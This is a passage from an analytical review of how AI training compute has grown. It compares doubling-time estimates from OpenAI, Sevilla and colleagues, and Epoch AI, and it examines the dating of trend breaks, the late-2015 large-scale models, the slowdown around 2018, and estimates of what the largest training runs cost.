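With twice as many systems over the same five years, the estimated doubling time is 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, so the small sample was not the main problem. The choice of period matters more, since extending it to 2022 raises the estimate to 5.7 months.

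Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part. This can happen because the fitted lines don't meet. The line for the first part ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. This drop flattens a single line fitted to all the models. OpenAI's period happened to begin with small academic networks and end just after a run of very expensive corporate projects.

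Sevilla and colleagues argue that separating out the largest models would also be enough to explain the difference. The table supports this less strongly, because removing those models from OpenAI's period lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes only about half the gap in slope. The interval includes 5.7 months, so their explanation may still be right. They prefer it partly because they believe a separate large-scale trend began in late 2015.

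OpenAI's own figures allow another check. OpenAI published worked estimates for 11 of the 15 systems in its analysis, and Epoch AI has estimates for two more, the image-recognition network GoogLeNet and a bot for the video game Dota 2. A trend line fitted to these 13, which leaves out only AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, gives a doubling time of 3.9 months. Dropping DQN, a 2013 Atari-playing system that used very little compute, lengthens this to 4.4 months. Three of the 15 systems therefore account for more than half of the difference in slope between OpenAI's result and the later one.

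The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has also changed. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, less than one two-hundredth of that. The difference probably depends on whether the operations spent on simulating games count as training. With the lower figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months. This doesn't reconcile the different estimates of growth, because the same list puts Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which implies that compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet and GNMT.

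Comparing two individual systems can thus produce almost any growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues state that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, which would require a doubling every 4.4 months until February 2022. Their trend, a doubling every 5.6 months, gives a factor of about 60 million. The larger factor presumably comes from comparing a small model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022.

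### 2010 or 2012

Neither study used a formal test to estimate the date of the break. OpenAI started its modern era with AlexNet, the first system on its original chart. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 after reviewing the history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

The case for 2012 rests on AlexNet's influence. The network won that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls it the widely acknowledged starting point of the shift to deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the field, described it as the catalyst for that shift in a review for *Nature*. Before 2012, many researchers had considered deep networks computationally impractical. ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, began in 2013.

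Sevilla and colleagues reply that little about AlexNet was new. Some earlier neural networks were at least as large, including a language model that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2010. That year, Dan Cireşan and colleagues described networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight by the paper's count. Both groups beat the previous best results on standard tests, Mikolov's in language and Cireşan's in recognising handwritten digits. Cireşan's group also won a traffic-sign recognition competition before AlexNet.

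Training on graphics chips (GPUs) began before the 2010–2012 speed-up. Researchers had explained the usefulness of GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009, Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters.

Speech researchers also turned to deep learning before computer vision researchers did. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton held a workshop on the subject in 2009, and by early 2012 four leading speech laboratories had written a joint paper in favour of the new methods. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton recalled that two graduate students in Toronto had built a better speech recogniser with deep learning in 2009, and that many of the best speech researchers had changed their minds before 2012. He called 2012 "the inflection point" for computer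 vision.

The evidence on when GPUs came into common use is unclear. Sevilla and colleagues say that training large models on them was already common in 2010, whereas OpenAI says that using them for machine learning was uncommon before 2012. The early examples show that some groups used GPUs, but not how many. The first of these examples date from the mid-2000s, so they don't point to 2010 in particular.

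More importantly, most of this evidence shows when the field adopted deep learning, which may not be when it started to use much more compute. Estimates of training compute are more direct evidence of the break.

Epoch AI now lists 15 notable models published between January 2010 and AlexNet's release at the end of September 2012. All of them lie above the old trend if one extends it from the figures of Sevilla and colleagues:

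| Period | Models | Median training compute (FLOP) | Old trend at mid-year (FLOP) | Median ÷ old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 5 |
| 2011 | 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | about 70 |
| 2012, before AlexNet | 5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 30 |

The gap in 2010 is small enough to be an error in the early estimates. The gaps in 2011 and 2012 are harder to explain this way, although the 15 models are not fully independent, since three are versions of one system trained on different data. A feature-learning system from July 2012 had already used more compute than AlexNet, at about 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP compared with 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Training compute had therefore probably departed from its earlier trend by 2011, before AlexNet made deep learning famous.

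OpenAI's grouping partly hides this. The last two systems in its older era appear to be Cireşan's digit-recognition networks, which belong to the new era if that era began in 2010. Counting them in the older era makes the old trend steeper and the break later.

Sevilla and colleagues report that their results don't change if they start the modern era in 2012 instead of 2010. The doubling time is 5.7 months from AlexNet onwards and 5.6 months from 2010. This shows that the later growth rate is robust, but it doesn't show which start date is better, because moving the start removes only five of the 98 models. Nevertheless, 2010 has become a conventional start date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for instance, dates the deep learning era from 2010 and cites Epoch AI's work for the growth of compute since then.

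### How uncertain the date is

The two trends themselves give a rough date for the break, the point at which they cross. If the early line is a₁ + b₁·t and the later one is a₂ + b₂·t, they cross at

t* = (a₁ − a₂) ÷ (b₂ − b₁).

The early line starts at about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 and rises by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. It is best to fit the later line only to models from AlexNet onwards, so that the choice of 2010 does not affect the answer. That line starts at about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in September 2012 and rises by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year. Extended backwards, it meets the early line in about 2008, earlier than either of the usual dates. When AlexNet appeared, the later line was already more than a hundred times above the early one.

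This is not a proper estimate of the break date. A search for the best kink would fit both slopes and the date together, and the two lines here rest on rounded figures. The formula is more useful for showing how errors move the date. If every early estimate is too low by e orders of magnitude, a₁ should be higher by e, and the crossing point moves later by

e ÷ (b₂ − b₁) = e ÷ (0.645 − 0.17) ≈ 2.1·e years.

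If all the early estimates are off by a factor of three, the break moves by a year, and a factor of ten moves it by about two years. (This uses the slope from 2010 onwards, but the slightly lower slope from AlexNet onwards gives almost the same answer.) The early estimates are so rough that they could all be ten times too low, in which case the lines would cross in about 2010. The estimates would have to be more than a hundred times too low for the lines to cross at AlexNet.

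Independent errors matter much less. If each of the 19 early estimates had its own random error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, their average would typically be off by 1 ÷ √19, or 0.23 orders of magnitude. That would move the crossing point by about six months.

The date of the break also depends on the slope of the early line, which is uncertain. If the early line pivots around 1990, roughly the middle of the early models' dates, it meets the later line in mid-2010 at the fast end of the published interval (a doubling every 16.2 months) and in 2006 at the slow end (31.3 months). This range of about four years does not include shared errors or uncertainty in the later line.

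No later study appears to have formally estimated the date. Epoch AI's 2024 break tests used only models from 2010 onwards, so they could not date a break at the start of their data. The starting year in such studies is sensible for describing recent growth, but choosing it assumes the speed-up's date instead of testing it.

Researchers have run such searches on other AI series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for a break in a measure of AI capabilities that combines results from many benchmarks. The best-fitting date was April 2024, when the measure's yearly growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the doubling that the study required to report an acceleration. In their work on research skill, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated their search with a general capability index in place of the release date, and the break appeared at the same model,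 GPT-5.2, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.003. A search of the full compute record since 1952 that used resampling and allowed for shared errors in the early estimates would be no harder.

### A sharp break or a gradual one

Growth may have accelerated smoothly, with no single break date. Epoch AI left this possibility for later work. In a blog post, Orban interprets OpenAI's two eras as smooth acceleration but does not fit a curve to the data.

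The simplest version, in which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, fits badly. If the early slope of 0.17 describes growth around 1990 and the later slope of 0.645 describes growth around 2017, the growth rate rises by about 0.018 orders of magnitude a year each year. It would then have been zero around 1980 and negative before that. Systems from 1952 would have used about as much compute as those from 2008, but they actually used about ten orders of magnitude less.

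Hyperbolic growth avoids this problem because it stays slow while compute is low. But the growth rate should have kept rising after 2010, as training compute increased by many more orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves from 2010 to May 2024 offers little support for that. Among notable models, the hyperbolic curve had a slightly worse BIC than a plain exponential, by 2.7 points, and a better one in 24 per cent of resamples. Among frontier models, its BIC was 37 points worse, and it was not better in any resample. Epoch AI still could not rule out some acceleration among notable models.

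A gradual change from one steady rate to another is much harder to exclude. If the growth rate rises evenly over a transition of W years, the resulting curve differs most from a sharp kink in the middle, where the gap is

(b₂ − b₁) × W ÷ 8.

For a transition lasting eight years, such as 2006 to 2014, this comes to 0.475 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of three. The gap is smaller in every other year and disappears at both ends. Models published in the same year often differ in compute by much more than a factor of three. The compute record strongly supports a change to a much faster growth rate, but we can't yet tell from it whether the change happened in a single year or took most of a decade.

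## The jump to much larger models in late 2015

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the growth of training compute split into two trends in late 2015. A few large companies began to train models with far more compute than the existing trend, starting with AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Other models stayed on the earlier trend. The claimed break is a jump in the level of compute that affects only some models.

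They put the jump at 10 to 100 times in their abstract and at two to three orders of magnitude in their conclusion. Both descriptions fit the lines they drew, because the gap between the lines narrows. Around the start of 2016, the line for large-scale models stands at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the line for "regular-scale" models at 3 × 10¹⁸, a difference of about 1,300 times. By February 2022 the lines have reached 6 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²², only 30 times apart. Compute doubled about every 10 months among the large-scale models and every 5.9 months among the rest. (The paper's tables give 9.9, 10.3 and 10.7 months for slightly different groups of 16 to 20 large-scale models.)

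If both trends continued, they would cross in about 2027, and regular models would then be larger than large-scale ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which reused the same group to study spending, points out that the largest systems cannot grow more slowly than the rest for long. It attributes the slower growth mainly to how the group was selected, which gives extra weight to a few extreme early models.

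### Choosing the large-scale models

Sevilla and colleagues began with a chart of the data and marked by eye the models that seemed to stand apart. They then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. The rule compares each model with others published within two years of it:

z = (log₁₀ compute of the model − average log₁₀ compute of its neighbours) ÷ standard deviation of its neighbours

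A model counts as large-scale if its z is at least 0.76, but this cut-off applies only from about 2016 onwards. A model from 2012 could be just as far above its contemporaries and still count as regular, so applying the rule could not have revealed a large-scale trend that began earlier.

They acknowledge that the choice was intuitive and that other readings of the data are possible. When Sevilla and colleagues announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the distinction "rather suspicious" and asked why several very large language models were not in the group. Sevilla replied that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". The cut-off was 0.72 at the time. The team then added a comparison of different cut-offs to the paper, covering 83 models from 2016 to 2022:

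| Cut-off (z) | Large-scale models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Regular models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 (4.9 to 9.9) |

The doubling times hardly change, which Sevilla and colleagues took as a sign that the result is robust. But every row of the table splits the same models into a higher and a lower group and fits a line to each. The comparison therefore shows that the exact position of the boundary matters little, but it can't show whether there are two distinct groups in the first place.

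### How sorting by height creates a gap

If there were only one trend and models scattered around it in a bell curve, about 22 per cent of them would still lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. The rule would then select about 19 of the 83 models. It selected 20.

Sorting alone would also produce a gap about as large as the one between the published lines. If models are spread around the trend in a bell curve, those above the cut-off lie on average 1.34 standard deviations above the trend and the others lie 0.39 below it, so the two groups are 1.7 standard deviations apart. The paper's fit for 2016 to 2022 implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the expected gap is about 2.2 orders of magnitude. The two published lines are 3.1 orders of magnitude apart at the start and 1.5 at the end, or 2.3 on average.

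There is also no sign of the gap one would expect near the boundary if the large-scale models were a distinct category. Lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54 adds 12 models to the group, whereas it would add about six if all the models followed a single bell curve. Sevilla and colleagues list 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side, including the image generator DALL-E and the Dota 2 bot OpenAI Five.

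A gap of two orders of magnitude between the lines is not evidence of a second trend, because the method would have produced such a gap even if there were only one trend. There may still have been two, since with 83 models, two overlapping groups could look much like one wide group.

### The case for two trends

Sevilla and colleagues give three reasons for preferring two trends. One is that the compute used to train regular models grew without interruption. It doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards, and the later trend line starts where the earlier one ends, at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

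However, the lines meet only because the later one leaves out the largest models while the earlier one includes them. With all models included, the later line starts at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly three times the level where the earlier line ends. This gap may reflect a small jump in the average, but the earlier line is based on 20 widely scattered models, and its end point is uncertain by about a factor of three.

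Sevilla and colleagues also argue that two trends better explain what happened after 2017. Alex Lyzhov had found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, compute would have grown more than 500-fold between the two. A separate trend that doubles every 10 months implies about ninefold growth, much closer to the observed 1.5. But they drew that trend in 2022, with both models already in their data. A single trend with AlphaGo Zero as an outlier would also explain these facts.

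Later models offer a fairer test. Epoch AI gives the large-scale group's growth as 2.3 times a year. At that rate, training compute for the largest model would have grown from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 to about 3 × 10²⁴ in March 2023 and 6 × 10²⁴ in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, released in those months, used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, about six and nine times as much. Both estimates are rough, but growth of four times a year from the same starting point comes within a factor of two of each.

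The slow growth was also an average of two very different periods. Among the seven large-scale models from AlphaGo to AlphaZero in December 2017, compute doubled every 3.0 months. Among the 15 from AlphaZero onwards, it doubled every 8.7 months. The trend line for the first group ends at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the line for the second starts thirty times lower, at 10²². The compute used for the largest models climbed steeply for two years, fell back and began to grow again, rather than jumping to a new level and then growing slowly.

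Sevilla and colleagues considered possible causes of the slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting huge models across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. They also warned that the slowdown might be noise. The chip shortage could not explain a change that began before 2020.

### Record-setting models

The record-setting models provide evidence of a jump without relying on the 0.76 rule. The line fitted to the records of 2009 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The line for the following years starts at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or at 10²¹ without the outliers AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Either way, the record rose by a factor of several hundred or more within a short time.

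These models provide much less evidence that growth slowed afterwards. Their training compute doubled every 7.2 months before 2016 and, excluding the two Go systems, every 7.5 months afterwards. Including those systems, the later doubling time is 8.5 months in the paper's table but about a year in its text. Each trend line is fitted to only seven to nine models, so none of these differences is large enough to mean much.

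There is also evidence for the jump outside Go. The training compute of GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, was more than 500 times the regular trend at the time. The evidence from outside Go matters because Epoch AI's lower current figure for AlphaGo Zero would put it well below the large-scale trend line. There is fairly good evidence that a few companies began to train far larger models around 2016, but much weaker evidence that these models formed a lasting trend with its own growth rate.

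### What the largest projects cost

The third argument for two trends is that companies suddenly became willing to spend much more on some models. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They call these figures rough, and none comes from the companies' accounts.

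The AlphaGo Zero figure originally comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind had reported that the system played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours, at about 0.4 seconds a move. Each machine had four TPUs (Google's AI chips), but DeepMind had not reported how many machines it used. The post calculated that, at 211 moves a game, DeepMind would have needed 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs. At the public rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, that run would have cost about $3 million. A second run lasted 40 days, produced 29 million games and used a network with twice as many layers, which brought the estimate to $35.4 million.

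That is the price an outsider would have paid to repeat the longer run, not what it cost Google, which makes the chips. The calculation also assumes that each machine played one game at a time. If a machine could play several at once, DeepMind would have needed fewer machines and the cost would be proportionally lower.

Estimates of AlphaStar's cost differ by a factor of about four. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) put it at over $3 million in cloud computing, while Sevilla and colleagues cite $12 million.

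In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li estimated that training GPT-3 would take one Nvidia V100 chip 355 years and cost $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour, the price at Lambda, the cloud company that published the article. Li divided the model's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by a chip speed of 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and assumed that the chip would run constantly at that speed, which was its theoretical maximum without the special circuits for matrix arithmetic.

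Epoch AI later applied one method to all systems. It estimated the purchase price of the hardware, spread this over two years of use and assumed 35 per cent utilisation. This gives $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero and between $0.7 million and $1.1 million for GPT-3. These figures exclude salaries, trial runs and electricity. Epoch AI put electricity at about a fifth of the hardware cost for GPT-3. The estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because they include different costs and use different methods to estimate the computing involved.

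The companies spent far more on these projects than was usual. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost 3.7 orders of magnitude more than the trend for its date. No publicly known model cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, four years later. PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022, cost more than either but was only 1.7 orders of magnitude above the trend, because the cost of ordinary projects had risen so much by then.

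But these costs are not independent evidence of a second trend, because Epoch AI calculated them by dividing each model's training compute by how much computing a dollar bought at the time. A model with unusually high compute automatically has an unusually high cost. Average spending did not accelerate either, growing by 0.55 orders of magnitude a year before September 2015 and by 0.44 afterwards. The companies' budgets or internal plans would be better evidence of a change in their willingness to spend. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that, without such information, they could not tell whether the much larger models were a new category of project or a continuation of the old trend.

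### From large-scale models to a running top ten

In a summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues describe the three eras as one of the paper's "more speculative contributions". In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 rule for identifying large-scale models with the running top ten that defines its frontier series. Epoch AI preferred the new definition because it is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what people mean by the frontier.

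The top-ten rule also selects models by how much compute they used, but it applies the same rule from 2010 onwards and so does not build in a break around 2016. When Epoch AI applied the old 0.76 rule to its newer data from 2010 to May 2024, the training compute of the selected models grew by a factor of 3.7 a year, compared with 2.3 in the original analysis of 2016 to 2022. The compute of the running top ten grew by a factor of 5.3 a year. Epoch AI kept the new approach in a later study of what drives compute growth, and found similar results whether it used the top five, ten or fifteen models.

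In 2024, Epoch AI also tested the series for a jump, and did not place one in late 2015. Among all notable models, a trend with a jump had a worse BIC than a plain exponential, and its best date was December 2018, with an interval from April 2013 to October 2023. Among the top ten models, where a jump by a few companies should be easier to see, the best date was again in 2018, and the main change was slower growth.

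## The slowdown around 2018

Computing prices fall far too slowly to offset a doubling of training compute every 3.4 months, so most of that growth has to come from higher spending. Within two months of OpenAI's 2018 analysis, researchers were estimating when that spending would become unaffordable.

### Forecasts that the trend would end

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, compared the growth of compute with the fall in its price. He used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Prices were falling by 0.08 orders of magnitude a year in recent data and 0.25 in the long run. The cost of the largest project was growing at the difference between the two:

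growth in cost = growth in compute − fall in price ≈ 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including trial runs. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one project, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on research in a year. The US government might manage $200 billion, or 1 per cent of national output, which is roughly what the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach the private limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's in five to six. Hardware a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, for an outer limit of about ten. (Carey's formula treats the 0.97 years that compute took to grow tenfold as if it were the growth rate, which makes these periods three to six months too long.)

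These were upper limits, and Carey noted that growth could stop sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic and told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Five more years of such growth from AlphaGo Zero would have led to a model trained with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2023, a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

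Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, in a report also called *AI and Compute*. A petaFLOP/s-day cost about $450 at Google's public prices. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, costing more than $450 million. By June 2026, a single model would have cost more than annual US GDP.

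Cheaper chips would hardly have delayed this. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of staying on the trend would still pass US output in May 2027. Each halving of the price would delay that date by only 3.4 months, the time compute takes to double on this trend. The supply of chips sets a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, and that by the end of 2025 training one model would require every chip in every data centre for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only a year. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, if it had not done so already.

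Many people had taken OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that the data could equally support the opposite view. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had yielded less progress than they realised. Such fast growth was also harder to sustain, so progress would slow fairly soon, with AI less advanced than people hoped. Garfinkel pointed out that researchers in other fields usually see rapidly growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for instance, worry that their research spending grows exponentially while progress in drug development only holds steady.

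A forum reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, agreed that the growth would soon end but questioned Garfinkel's first step. It argued that people could not measure AI capabilities precisely, so the systems might have been more capable than anyone thought. It also noted that there were no good data on how recent projects compared with the trend, and that growth might already have slowed.

### GPT-3 and the old trend

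Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute of the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the three years before. Sevilla and colleagues cite this work for the claim that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. To return to the trend, a developer would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

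Lohn and Musser nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. By their own figures, GPT-3 used 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days when the trend implied 20,000. The shortfall equals only about eight months of growth at the old pace, which may be why they did not count it as an interruption.

The two accounts differ mainly in their starting point. If the trend line was at 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, it was at only about 36 when AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. OpenAI estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860, about 50 times more. The trend line therefore implied about six times as much compute as GPT-3 used, while growth at the same pace from AlphaGo Zero implied nearly 300 times as much. Most of the slowdown that Lyzhov described was a return to the trend line after an extreme outlier.

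Lyzhov's estimates were also open to dispute. One reader pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AlphaStar, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. That calculation assumed that DeepMind trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov counted 12 agents for 44 days and got 2 × 10²³. Another reader then found that Lyzhov had confused Google's TPU chips with the boards that carry them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²².

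The figure for AlphaGo Zero matters even more. If Epoch AI's much lower current estimate is right, GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Compute then doubled every 3.5 months between the two, in line with OpenAI's trend. But on that estimate, Google's 2016 translation system GNMT also used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Compute doubled every 7.9 months from GNMT to GPT-3, compared with every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT. Comparing pairs of models is weak evidence, but this comparison suggests a slowdown even without a Go system.

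### A kink at the frontier

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, tested for a slowdown statistically, using Epoch AI's data but keeping only models with at least a tenth of the previous record-holder's compute. A kinked line had a Bayesian information criterion (BIC) 32 points lower than a straight one, and he considered a difference of 5 to 10 points strong evidence. Using the Akaike information criterion, a similar score that penalizes extra parameters less in a sample of this size, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

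The result is less certain than this probability suggests. The calculation compares only two equations, treats the models' errors as independent, and does not account for the effect of Lohn's selection rule, under which one extreme record sets the threshold for later models. With OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero's training compute, a later model needed 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to qualify.

Epoch AI considered Lohn's rule too sensitive to outliers and used its own running top ten instead. In its 2024 appendix, it fitted several trends to these frontier models from 2010 to May 2024, with and without the Go systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The table compares each trend that has a break with a single exponential.

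| Go systems | Trend | BIC difference | Break date (interval) | Growth after break (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Kink | −20.9 | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) | 4.17× |
| Excluded | Jump | −19.2 | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014 to June 2020) | 4.82× |
| Included | Kink | −37.9 | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) | 3.33× |
| Included | Jump | −44.2 | June 2018 (Dec 2016 to April 2019) | 4.35× |

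Epoch AI's tables label the kinked trend "discrete acceleration", which is confusing because growth slowed at the frontier. The label covers any sudden change in the growth rate, including a slowdown.

Epoch AI prefers the first row of the table, in which growth slowed to 4.2 times a year in January 2018, a doubling every 5.8 months. This slowdown is much milder than the near-standstill Lyzhov described, and the new rate is close to the 4.1 times a year that Epoch AI finds for all notable models since 2010. Epoch AI calls the evidence for a slowdown "strong" but also concludes that growth has not slowed in recent years. Both can be true if growth slowed once, around 2018, and then held steady.

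The BIC improvement of 21 points is large, and the kink had a lower BIC than the single line in every resample. Cross-validation supports the kink much less clearly. It reduced the average squared error on omitted models by only about 4 per cent, from 0.53 to 0.51, while a jump raised the error to 0.54. Shocks at the frontier also probably last for several years, so a change in slope is more likely to arise by chance than these tests assume.

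The date is uncertain as well. Epoch AI gives October 2016 to August 2019 as an 80 per cent interval in its main text but as a 90 per cent interval in its table. If 80 per cent is correct, the 90 per cent interval would be about a quarter wider, assuming a bell curve.

A forecaster in mid-2020 could easily have missed the slowdown. Epoch AI finds that a single line fitted to frontier models up to June 2020, more than two years after the supposed break, gives growth of 6.9 times a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, over three times the estimate for GPT-4. For December 2023, it gives about five times the estimate for Gemini Ultra.

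### The effect of the two Go systems

Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero nearly doubles the BIC advantage of a kink, from 21 points to 38, and lowers the fitted growth rate after the break from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. The Go systems lie far above the trend just before the break, so they pull up the end of the first line. Because the two lines must meet at a kink, the second line then starts higher and has to rise more slowly to reach the models of 2024. Over the six years to May 2024, the difference between the two growth rates compounds to a factor of about four, roughly how much higher the second line starts.

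If the lines do not have to meet, the fitted trend can drop after the Go systems and then grow faster. The trend with a jump therefore gives a break in June 2018 and later growth of 4.35 times a year. Its BIC is the lowest of the trends that include the two systems, by about six points. Epoch AI acknowledges this in a footnote, although it calls the kink the best fit in its main text.

Including the Go systems also makes the date of the kink look more certain than it is. With them, the interval runs only from December 2016 to January 2018, a period that includes AlphaGo Zero's appearance in October 2017. The interval is probably narrow more because of where two extreme points fall than because of better evidence about the field. If Epoch AI's lower current training compute figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, that system should no longer have this effect.

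Including the two Go systems also changes which other models count as frontier models, because they take two places in the running top ten and keep about seven other models out. The BIC scores and p-values in the appendix together imply a sample of about 96 models without the Go systems and 91 with them.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty models. A trend with a jump fit better than a single exponential each time, by 38 to 53 BIC points, and in all resamples. The break therefore does not depend on choosing the top ten. However, these tests appear to include the Go systems, because the top-ten result of 40 points is much closer to the 44 points found with those systems than to the 19 found without them. The tests also look for a jump rather than a kink, so they do not show that a kink would remain the preferred model at every cut-off.

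### No clear break among all notable models

Across all 333 notable models, adding a kink to the trend worsened the BIC by 6.2 points, which favors a single exponential. But a chi-squared test of the same kink gave a p-value of 0.011, which most researchers would call significant.

The chi-squared test and the BIC use the same measure of how much the kink improves the fit, but compare it with different thresholds. The measure is twice the increase in log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the observed data under the fitted equation. Epoch AI's figures imply that the kink adds three parameters and that the measure is about 11.2. This is above the chi-squared test's 5 per cent threshold of 7.8, but below the BIC penalty of 3 × ln 333, or 17.4, so only the chi-squared test favours including the kink. The two are more likely to disagree in a large data set, because the BIC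 penalty grows with the number of models and the chi-squared threshold does not.

The 6.2-point difference also depends on how many parameters are counted. A kink adds two, a change in slope and a break date. With two, the penalty would be 11.6 and the BIC scores would be almost equal, so the data do not favour a single exponential as clearly as the difference suggests.

But the p-value overstates the evidence for a break, because the chi-squared test assumes that researchers fixed the equation before they saw the data. Epoch AI instead tried about 300 dates and kept the one with the lowest BIC. An improvement of 11.2 is less surprising for the best of 300 dates than for a date chosen in advance. Counting the date as a parameter corrects for only part of this. Simulating the whole search, as Hansen did for US output, would show how much of the apparent break among notable models is due to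 the search.

The resamples give little support for a break. The kink had a lower BIC than the single exponential in only 42 per cent of them. The best-fitting date for the kink was December 2018, but the interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the period searched. The interval for growth after the break runs from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. The upper end is implausibly high, probably because the break falls so late in some resamples that a few months of data determine the final slope.

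The best-fitting kink is also in the opposite direction from the one at the frontier, with growth rising to 5.6 times a year. This could mean that smaller projects were catching up with the largest ones, but the evidence is too weak to show this. There is fairly good evidence of a slowdown around 2018 among the largest models, but no sign of one in the field as a whole. The separate large-scale trend that Sevilla and colleagues proposed is another way to describe this difference.

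### Possible causes

Carey's spending limits came too late to explain a slowdown in 2018. He expected private companies to reach their limit between 2021 and 2023, when a single project would cost $20 billion. Even by the highest estimates, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 cost far less than that. Companies may still have set themselves much lower limits. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 million for Google's whole T5 language-model project and note that OpenAI received $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. A laboratory with a budget of $500 million could not have continued the old trend for long after 2020, but it could have afforded a larger model than GPT-3.

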